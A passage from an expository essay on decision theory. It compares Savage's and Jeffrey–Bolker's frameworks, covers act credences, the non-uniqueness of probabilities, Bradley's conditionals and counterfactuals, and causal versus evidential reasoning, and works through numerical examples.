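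Savage's theory fails the test of richness because "I choose f" is not an event and so has no probability. It fails the test of austerity because the agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including, in the post's example, one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. Adding the agent's choices to the states fixes the first failure but makes the second worse. In the table of the cook's choices, even using the bowl then becomes a contradictory act.

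Richness does not settle the dispute about act credences. In the comments on the post, the posters explain that they want the theory to include any beliefs the agent has, but are not saying which beliefs it should have. Someone who agrees with Levi could accept this and still deny that a deliberating agent has beliefs about its current options.

#### Stretching the word "state"

One commenter objects that Savage's theory can be rich if we interpret its terms more loosely. An act can be anything the agent ranks, and a state can be whatever determines the consequence when combined with an act, so neither has to be external to the agent.

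This works for many beliefs about oneself. A state can include the student's laziness, her current mood, or a brain lesion, since each is compatible with both studying and relaxing. But a state has to combine with *every* act to determine a consequence, and "I relax" cannot combine with studying. A looser definition can therefore include the causes of her choice, but not the choice itself.

#### Austerity and what might have been

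Another commenter worries about austerity and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The posters accept that a strict form of austerity excludes some counterfactuals, but see this as an advantage. They think we can often reinterpret the useful ones as claims about the future. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and learns after each choice what was in both. "I should have gone into the other room" can mean that the other room is the better choice next time.

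This explains regret about repeated choices but not regret about a decision that will never recur, and the posters grant that not every counterfactual can be reinterpreted in this way. Austerity can also cause trouble before a choice. If the student becomes certain that she will relax, a strictly austere theory must leave out "I study", so she can no longer compare the two options. To keep both in the theory, she has to remain at least slightly uncertain about what she will do, much as Levi requires.

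#### Beliefs that undermine themselves

A third commenter questions whether every proposition that seems meaningful should have a probability. Suppose someone wakes on seven days, each time with no memory of the days before, and picks one of two envelopes. The money's location depends on her earlier choices. If she always picks the first envelope, she finds money only on the first day. The commenter argues that no probability for "the money is in the first envelope today" will guide her well, because acting on that probability changes how often the proposition is true.

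The posters reply that a careful treatment of "today" might solve the problem, but they concede that in some cases the agent may have no stable belief available. Any theory that includes an agent's beliefs about things that depend on its own choices faces this problem, which Savage avoids by leaving such beliefs out.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Researchers who study *embedded agency* treat an agent as part of the environment it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents. It focuses mainly on artificial agents that learn alongside others, each of which has to predict agents that are also predicting it. Similar problems arise in game theory. Rabinowicz notes that the usual assumption that everyone knows that everyone is rational implies that each player knows that it is rational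 itself. He also notes that Aumann has used models in which players assign probabilities to their own choices.

In the standard theory of learning agents, an agent has beliefs about its environment but not about its own *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. Meulemans and colleagues instead give it beliefs about whole *universes*. A universe λ specifies how likely the agent is to take each action after a given history, and how likely it is to observe various things afterwards. The agent spreads its confidence over many universes, and revises it after taking an action as well as after observing a result. If w(λ) is the agent's confidence in universe λ after some history, then once it takes action a, this becomes

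w(λ | a) = w(λ) · λ(a) / ρ(a),

where λ(a) is the probability of the action in that universe and ρ(a) is its average over all the universes, weighted by the agent's confidence in each. This average is the agent's act credence, and Meulemans and colleagues call these credences its *self-model*.

Suppose the agent plays one round of a game with a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each copy independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, its confidence in the more cooperative universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability that the copy cooperates becomes

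0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The agent gives its copy a 0.82 chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates, and a 0.18 chance if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 0.82 × 3 = 2.46 and defecting is worth 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72, so the agent cooperates. An agent that did not learn from its own action would give the copy a 0.5 chance of cooperating either way. It would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3, so it would defect.

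This is evidential reasoning, the kind that supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues choose it partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's action doesn't cause its copy to cooperate. An agent with the same beliefs about universes could reason causally instead, by revising those beliefs only in response to what it observes.

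The theory also avoids contradictory acts. A universe specifies what would probably follow if the agent cooperated and if it defected, but it does not assign a result of cooperating to a history in which the agent defects. For this to work, the agent can be nearly certain of what it will do, but it must give every possible action a positive probability, since it otherwise could not work out what to expect given that action.

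Spohn's claim that act credences play no role is partly right here. When the agent looks for the best policy, it replaces its self-model with the policy it is considering, so merely expecting to take an action does not change that action's value. But to learn from its own actions, the agent needs a probability for each action in each universe and a credence in each universe, which together determine its act credences. Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do later. Levi would allow such predictions.

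An agent's predictions about itself and its surroundings eventually become accurate if it gives positive probability to the true universe, which includes its own policy. This condition is hard to guarantee because the policy depends on which universes the agent considers. Adding a universe that contains the agent's policy may change the policy, so that another universe is needed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a suitable collection of universes that includes every computable one. Unlike Savage, they don't require every mathematically possible function, so Cantor's argument doesn't rule out their collection. But they assume the probabilities that Savage wanted to derive from preferences.

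## Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, in which acts are propositions

A theory that gives up Savage's division between acts, states and consequences can derive probabilities from preferences and include the agent's beliefs about its own choice, while leaving out impossible acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed such a theory in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. In their theory, all beliefs and desires are about *propositions*, such as "the egg is rotten", "I break the egg into the bowl" and "I eat a six-egg omelette". An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

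### An algebra of propositions

We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "A and B" is then the overlap of the two sets, "A or B" is their union, and "not A" is the set of all worlds outside A. A collection of propositions is a *Boolean algebra* if applying "and", "or" and "not" to its members always gives another member. Every such collection includes a *tautology*, which is true in all worlds, and a *contradiction*, which is true in none. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the contradiction.

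An algebra is *atomless* if we can divide every proposition in it, apart from the contradiction, into two more specific ones that are both possible. In Broome's illustration, which uses Savage's example of a swim, "I have a swim with friends" divides according to whether I get cramp, and "I swim and get cramp" divides according to whether I drown. Since the division never ends, nothing in the algebra is a consequence in Savage's sense, with a value that no further uncertainty could affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the assumption that the algebra is atomless in the same way as Savage's P6, by adding a coin that one could toss again and again. Bolker also requires the algebra to be *complete*, so that it contains the "or" of any set of incompatible propositions, even an infinite set.

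### Desirability

*Desirability* measures how much the agent would welcome the news that a proposition is true. If A₁ to Aₙ are incompatible and cover every way in which A could be true, then

Des(A) = P(A₁ | A) · Des(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | A) · Des(Aₙ),

where P(A₁ | A) is the probability of A₁ given A. Suppose a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10, getting cramp but reaching the shore 0, and drowning −1,000. If a swimmer with cramp has a 2 per cent chance of drowning, then

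Des(swim and cramp) = 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −20.

If a tenth of swims lead to cramp, then

Des(swim) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

We also get 7 if we divide the swim directly into its three possible results. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain, the answer never depends on how finely we divide a proposition, which removes Savage's problem with small worlds. In the health insurance example, describing consequences only by income led to the wrong choice for someone who needed money more when ill. In Jeffrey's theory, "I buy insurance and have £30,000" is true only if the buyer is in poor health, so its desirability already reflects the greater need.

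The formula also uses probabilities given the act, so it doesn't require act–state independence. The student who was more likely to pass if she studied can use "pass" and "fail" without constructing any other states, and the formula gives studying the higher value.

### Why no impossible act enters

The shopper choosing between lemonade and cocoa had 16 acts in Savage's domain, and 12 of them were contradictory. In Jeffrey's theory, her two drinks and two kinds of weather give four basic possibilities: lemonade in the heat, lemonade in the cold, cocoa in the heat and cocoa in the cold. Combining these with "or" produces 2⁴ = 16 propositions. Only one is contradictory, and she does not have to rank it.

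We can still write down "it is cold and I drink lemonade in hot weather", but this is the same proposition as every other contradiction. Savage's domain contains many different contradictory acts because its acts assign consequences to states whether or not the two are compatible. Combining propositions with "and", "or" and "not" can never produce more than one contradictory proposition.

Broome's objection to Savage was that nobody can make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin. Jeffrey's algebra contains the proposition "the coin lands heads and it is fine, or the coin lands tails and it rains". But this proposition requires only that the coin and the weather happen to match, so the agent can rank it while believing that the coin has no effect on the weather.

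For the same reason, an "or" does not replace a spliced act. Suppose the shopper thinks that heat and cold are equally likely and, independently, that there is a 0.8 chance that she will buy lemonade. Lemonade in the heat is worth 12 to her and cocoa in the cold 8. Savage's act of having whichever drink suits the weather is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. But the proposition that her drink *will* suit the weather has a desirability of

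0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2,

because if her drink does suit the weather, she has probably bought lemonade and it is probably hot. Savage can give the two consequences any probabilities he likes by attaching them to suitable events. In Jeffrey's theory, they keep the probabilities they already have.

### Averaging and Impartiality

Bolker's theorem assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy two further axioms.

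- **Averaging:** suppose A and B are incompatible. If the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers A to "A or B" and "A or B" to B. If it is indifferent between A and B, then it is indifferent among all three.
- **Impartiality:** suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and not equally good, then it is indifferent between them for every such C.

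Averaging is easy to accept. If "A or B" is true, then either A or B is true, so learning "A or B" can't be better news than learning the better of the two, or worse news than learning the worse. Averaging replaces the Sure-Thing Principle but requires much less, and it doesn't imply that the student should relax. Savage's argument for relaxing used a spliced act that results in relaxing if she passes and studying if she fails. Jeffrey's theory has no such act, only the proposition that she either relaxes and passes or studies and fails.

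Impartiality provides a test for equal probability. Suppose someone in a raffle values a toaster and a kettle at 0 and a car at 10. Her chances are 2 per cent for the toaster, 3 per cent for the kettle and 2 per cent for the car. The news that she has won either the toaster or the car is worth 5 to her, because the two are equally likely. The news that she has won either the kettle or the car is worth only 4, because the kettle is more likely than the car. She would be indifferent between the two pieces of news only if the toaster and the kettle were equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result if we replace the car with any other prize that she likes more or less than the toaster and the kettle.

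Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality has little appeal by itself: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we have to explain the axiom by assuming that the agent already averages desirabilities by probability, which the theorem is supposed to prove. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same defect, since we also need expected utility to explain why bets with equal prizes reveal equal probabilities.

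Bolker proved that if preferences on a complete, atomless Boolean algebra satisfy these conditions, then there are a probability P and a desirability Des that obey Jeffrey's formula and reproduce the ranking. The theorem does not require constant acts. Bolker's proof constructs P and a second quantity, the product of probability and desirability, which also adds up over incompatible propositions. Dividing this product by P gives Des. Jeffrey connected this result about quotients to his framework in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978).

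### One ranking, two supporters

The theorem does not provide a unique probability. For example, two football supporters are waiting for their team's cup match, which cannot end in a draw but may be cancelled. The calm supporter thinks that winning and losing are equally likely, and losing would upset her as much as winning would please her. The anxious supporter thinks that winning is three times as likely as losing, but losing would upset her three times as much as winning would please her.

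| Proposition | Calm: probability | Calm: desirability | Anxious: probability | Anxious: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 4/3 |
| Win or cancelled | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.875 | 4/7 |
| Cancelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win or lose | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win, lose or cancelled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lose or cancelled | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0.625 | −4/5 |
| Lose | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

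Both supporters rank the seven propositions in the same order, including ties. Dividing the propositions further by coin tosses that neither supporter cares about would not reveal a difference. So even a complete ranking does not determine whether winning and losing are equally probable. The Impartiality test can't determine this either, because it compares the probabilities only of equally good propositions.

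If we set the desirability of the tautology to 0, then we can replace any P and Des that fit a ranking with

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + c · Des(A))

Des′(A) = a · Des(A) / (1 + c · Des(A)),

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps 1 + c · Des(A) positive for every A. The anxious supporter's numbers come from the calm supporter's with a = 1 and c = ¼. Since desirability here runs from −2 to 2, c can be anything between −½ and ½, and the probability of winning can be anything between 0 and 0.5. The probability of a cancelled match cannot change, because a cancelled match is exactly as good as the tautology.

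If the tautology's desirability need not be 0, then the general transformation is

Des′(A) = (a · Des(A) + b) / (c · Des(A) + d)

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · Des(A) + d),

where ad − bc is positive, c · Des(A) + d is positive for every A, and c · Des + d equals 1 for the tautology. Savage's theorem allows only the special case where c = 0 and d = 1.

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, the AI researcher Abram Demski represents each proposition as a vector whose two coordinates are its probability and its probability multiplied by its desirability. The slope of the vector is therefore the proposition's desirability. To combine incompatible propositions with "or", we add their vectors. For the calm supporter, winning is (0.25, 0.5) and losing is (0.25, −0.5). Sliding each vector sideways in proportion to its height gives the anxious supporter's vectors, (0.375, 0.5) and (0.125, −0.5). This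 changes the slopes but not their order, and preferences reveal only the order. Although the picture makes this freedom to change probabilities and desirabilities look natural, the two supporters really do disagree about how likely their team is to win.

#### Why Savage's probabilities are unique

Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation that Savage draws on more preferences, including preferences among gambles that may be causally impossible. Leaving those gambles out therefore leads directly to the loss of uniqueness.

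This disadvantage is smaller than it may seem. Savage's preferences fit any probabilities that are positive in every state, unless we adopt the convention that constant acts are equally good in every state. Bolker's theorem needs no such convention, and once we choose a zero and a unit for desirability, it leaves only the number c undetermined.

The constant c has to be 0 only when some propositions are as good as we like and others as bad as we like. Any other value would then make 1 + c · Des(A) negative for some A, so the probabilities are unique. Savage's theory excludes this case because it requires utility to be bounded. If prizes could be worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, Savage could attach them to events with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the gamble would have infinite expected utility. Jeffrey cannot attach prizes to events at will, so he has to use the probabilities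 the agent already gives the prizes. If those are ¼, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, the prizes contribute ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1.

But Broome knows of no intuitive description of what makes preferences unbounded in both directions. Having no best or worst proposition is not enough.

### Remedies for the loss of uniqueness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be a main reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many of them want to infer beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right on this point, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine an agent's beliefs. He adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are, and requires it to meet conditions from the mathematician C. Villegas. Together with Bolker's conditions, these make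 the probability unique, and the desirability unique once its zero and unit are chosen.

For the supporters, a single judgement is enough. If one of them considers winning and losing equally likely, then c is 0, and she is the calm supporter. Joyce's remedy requires her to have beliefs that her preferences do not reveal. Savage wanted to avoid this requirement, but if Karni's objection is right, he did not.

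In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one of the posters instead describes the range of probabilities as a built-in form of imprecision. That description may fit an agent with vague opinions, but not the calm supporter, who has a definite opinion that her ranking doesn't express.

#### Adding conditionals

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps preference as the only starting point but adds conditional prospects such as "if it rains, the trip is cancelled". The conditionals are *indicative*, which means that they concern what is true if something turns out to be the case, not what would have been true if things had been different. The probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. If A₁ to Aₙ are incompatible and cover all the possibilities, then "if A₁, then B₁; …; if Aₙ, then Bₙ" is worth

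P(A₁) · Des(A₁ and B₁) + … + P(Aₙ) · Des(Aₙ and Bₙ).

This is Savage's formula, except that the value of a consequence may depend on the state. Jeffrey's formula still applies to ordinary propositions, so Bradley regards the two theories as parts of one larger theory.

To see how conditionals distinguish the supporters, take a fair coin that they know has no effect on the match.

| Prospect | Calm supporter | Anxious supporter |
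|---|---|---|
| (Heads and win) or (tails and lose) | 0 | 0 |
| If heads, win; if tails, lose | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0 | 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −4/3 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 |

The "or" proposition does not help, because the anxious supporter thinks that, if it is true, a win is three times as likely as a loss. Under the conditional, a win and a loss have the probabilities of heads and tails instead. The calm supporter is indifferent between the conditional and a cancelled match, while the anxious supporter would rather have the match cancelled.

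#### Whether impossible prospects return

The conditional that distinguishes the supporters closely resembles the gamble that Broome objected to, in which a coin determines the weather. So the prospects that Jeffrey removed return in part, in a milder form, and they restore uniqueness. The supporter has to judge how welcome it would be if the coin and the match were related in this way, but she need not imagine that anybody has offered her a match decided by a coin. It is still hard to say how she should make that judgment when the coin and the match have no actual connection.

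The problem of consequences that contradict their states does not recur in Bradley's algebra. For example, "if it is cold, I drink lemonade in hot weather" is equivalent to "if it is cold, then a contradiction is true", which is equivalent to the contradiction. The agent does not rank this conditional or any longer conditional that includes it.

The hospital's contradictory act is less simple. "If the coin lands heads, Ann wins a fair toss; if it lands tails, Ann wins a fair toss" stays in the algebra because each half is consistent. It is contradictory as a plan but makes sense as an indicative conditional. Someone who has heard that Ann won a fair toss, but not which side of the coin was hers, could accept both halves.

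A more serious difficulty for Bradley is his assumption that, for any two propositions, some further condition would make the first exactly as good as the second. He concedes that this assumption is strong, and Joyce's asteroid example counts against assumptions of this kind. Bradley says that the assumption only makes his result easier to prove.

Bradley also assumes that, for any two prospects, there is a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs, and that every prospect has an opposite. Desirability then has no upper or lower limit, so Bolker's theorem already gives unique probabilities. He says that a restricted version of this assumption would be enough but would need more complicated mathematics. Conditionals would help make the probabilities unique only under such a version, since otherwise unbounded desirability is sufficient.

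### What would have happened

Indicative conditionals can't represent the hospital's preference for a fair toss. Once we know that the coin has landed heads, we learn nothing of interest from "if it landed tails, Ann got the kidney". But the fairness of Bob's win depends on whether Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add counterfactuals to Jeffrey's theory. In their version, a basic possibility is a list of worlds rather than a single world. The list contains the actual world and the world that would be actual under each of several suppositions. Sets of these lists form a Boolean algebra, so Bolker's theorem applies without a new proof.

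| What happens | What would have happened otherwise | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Bob gets the kidney | On tails, Ann would have got it | 1 |
| Tails, and Ann gets the kidney | On heads, Bob would have got it | 1 |
| Heads, and Bob gets the kidney | On tails, Bob would have got it | 0 |
| Tails, and Ann gets the kidney | On heads, Ann would have got it | 0 |

A toss that gives the kidney to Bob on heads and to Ann on tails is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while giving it to either patient outright is worth 0. The contradictory act no longer arises because "fair" is no longer part of the consequence. If Ann gets the kidney on heads and would also have got it on tails, the hospital has given it to her outright.

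The same method represents the common preferences in the Allais problem, where the relevant counterfactual is what the agent would have won by choosing differently. Jeffrey's original theory does not require the Sure-Thing Principle, but it cannot represent the Allais preferences if we describe the consequences only as amounts of money, or the preference in the kidney case if we describe them only as who gets the kidney.

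Bradley and Stefánsson find that desirability in this larger theory takes the form of expected utility only if what would have happened doesn't affect the value of what did happen, and the two are probabilistically independent. The second requirement is hard to accept. If a prize is in one of two boxes, and I open one and find it empty, I can be certain that I would have won by opening the other. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require agents to maximise expected utility.

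Their version of expected utility is more demanding than Savage's, because it has to work however coarsely we describe the consequences. They reply that restricting it to complete descriptions would narrow their objection without removing it, since Savage's defender would still have to set aside the cases that Allais and Diamond described. Their own model also has a drawback. It assumes that there is always a fact about what would have happened, such as how an untossed coin would have landed.

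### Agents that are certain what they will do

In Jeffrey's theory, "I use the saucer" is a proposition like any other, so the cook gives it a probability, called an act credence, as well as a desirability. Act credences do not directly affect the comparison between the bowl and the saucer, because the desirability of each act depends on what is probable *given* that act. Those who deny that a deliberating agent has such credences think the theory describes choice from the wrong point of view. The Encyclopedia remarks that the agent seems to assess its own options from a third-person perspective.

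If the cook becomes certain of using the saucer, "I use the bowl" has a probability of 0, and Averaging does not allow the agent to rank such a proposition. If B has no chance of being true, "A or B" is as good as A, but Averaging requires it to be worse than A whenever the agent prefers A to B. Bolker solves this by leaving every proposition with a probability of 0 out of the ranking. "I use the saucer" is then exactly as desirable as the tautology, and the desirability of the other two acts is undefined.

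Jeffrey replied that we should compare the agent's desirabilities before and after deciding. The cook can then say that deciding on the saucer was an improvement. But Joyce objects in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that someone who has settled on one act should still be able to compare the others. For example, the cook may want to explain that the saucer is better than the bowl and the bowl is better than throwing the egg away.

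Joyce repairs the theory with *Rényi–Popper measures*, which take the probability of one proposition given another as basic instead of calculating it from unconditional probabilities. The probability that the egg is good, given that the cook uses the bowl, can then be 0.9 even if the cook is certain not to use it. Using the bowl is still worth 90 and throwing the egg away 71. This relaxes the requirement of austerity, since the agent again ranks things it is certain will not happen. But the cook could have used the bowl, whereas hot-weather lemonade on a cold day is impossible.

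### Evidence and causes

*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* mentions the loss of uniqueness and another standard criticism, that Jeffrey's theory values an act partly for the things it is evidence of, even if it does nothing to cause them. The theory therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Broome finds the same structure in economic policy, when a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply and the public has probably predicted its decision. The numbers are illustrative.

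| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't expand** | no change (0) | depression (−10) |
| **Expand** | increased employment (5) | inflation (−5) |

Expanding is better by 5 whatever the public expects. But if the public's prediction is right 90 per cent of the time, Jeffrey's formula assigns a value of −1 to not expanding and −4 to expanding. Most of the economists Broome cites on the problem think the government should expand.

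Broome replies that the theory may be right about value even if it is wrong about decisions. It would be good news if the government kept the money supply constant, because the public would probably have expected this and the economy would be stable. Causal decision theory cannot express the sense in which a constant money supply is better. The reply suits Broome's purpose of studying how good different prospects are for society, but it leaves an agent without advice on what to do.

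Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, accepts that Jeffrey's theory can recommend acts that are sure to leave the agent worse off. He locates the mistake in the standpoint from which the agent evaluates its acts, not in Jeffrey's account of value. An agent should ask how good things would be on the *supposition* that it performs an act. Evidential decision theorists treat this like learning that it will perform the act. Causal decision theorists ask what the act would bring about. For them, supposing that the government expands does not change what the public already expects. If q is the probability that the public expects expansion, then

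- don't expand: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−10) = −10q
- expand: (1 − q) × 5 + q × (−5) = 5 − 10q

and expanding is better by 5 whatever q is.

#### Joyce's theorem

Joyce proves a single theorem for both theories. It starts from a ranking of how likely propositions are under various suppositions and a ranking of how desirable they are. The first ranking might compare "inflation, supposing we expand" with "depression, supposing we don't". If the rankings satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability for each proposition under each supposition, and a desirability that is unique except for its zero and unit. Further conditions on the likelihood ranking specify whether supposing an act means learning of it or bringing it about.

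The proof first applies a version of Bolker's theorem to each supposition separately, which gives each one its own scale of desirability. Joyce then matches the scales by finding propositions under different suppositions that are equally good, which is possible if the scales overlap. In the cook's case they overlap, since the results of using the bowl range from 0 to 100, those of using the saucer from 75 to 95, and those of throwing the egg away from 70 to 80. Joyce assumes that any two scales overlap either directly or through a chain of others. He admits that he rules out the exceptions "by fiat", but this assumption is much weaker than the assumption that every catastrophe has something to make up for it.

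The theorem requires comparisons across suppositions, and Bradley doubts that these are preferences. From where we stand now, we can judge whether one hill would look higher from the north than another would look from the south. Bradley accepts such comparisons because we make them from a single point of view. He thinks that comparisons across suppositions seem to require us to compare a judgement made in the north with one made in the south. His objection shows that these comparisons are a further assumption, which Bolker's theorem did not need. It does not show that they are senseless, since Joyce's agent has to make them whenever it weighs one act against another.

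### Dividing acts more finely

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) apply Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to agents who are still working out what they value. They chose it because it lets agents assign probabilities to their own acts, and because any more detailed description of an act is already a proposition in the algebra.

In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first they consider only how much of it each would get, but then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. Suppose the arborist values "share the orange" at 5 because she thinks she would be equally likely to get a share worth 8 or one worth 2. If she distinguishes the two ways of sharing, and the choice is hers, she can choose the one worth 8.

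London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected value if it takes no effort, the agent thinks the finer acts might differ in value, and the agent's current valuation equals its expected valuation after reflecting. If reflection takes effort and brings diminishing returns, the agent should continue until the next distinction is no longer worth the effort. They also show that in a two-person game where one player's gain is the other's loss, one player's reflection can be expected to create outcomes that benefit both, provided the players' new valuations need not be exactly opposed.

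The theorem depends on the agent being able to choose between the finer acts. An atomless algebra guarantees that finer propositions exist, but not that the agent can choose which of them to make true. London and Mohseni allow for this limitation by letting the set of available acts be finite.

Their condition on current valuations also assumes that utility is unique except for its zero and unit, which Bolker's theorem guarantees only if desirability is unbounded in both directions. Suppose an act is now worth 0, and reflection is equally likely to raise its value to 2 or lower it to −2. The average is 0, as they require. On the anxious supporter's scale, the two values become 4/3 and −4, which average −4/3. The condition still holds if we also change the chances to three in four for the higher value and one in four for the lower, as the transformation of probabilities requires. So preferences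 alone do not determine whether an agent with given expectations about its own reflection meets the condition. We would first need something like Joyce's ranking of beliefs to fix the scale.
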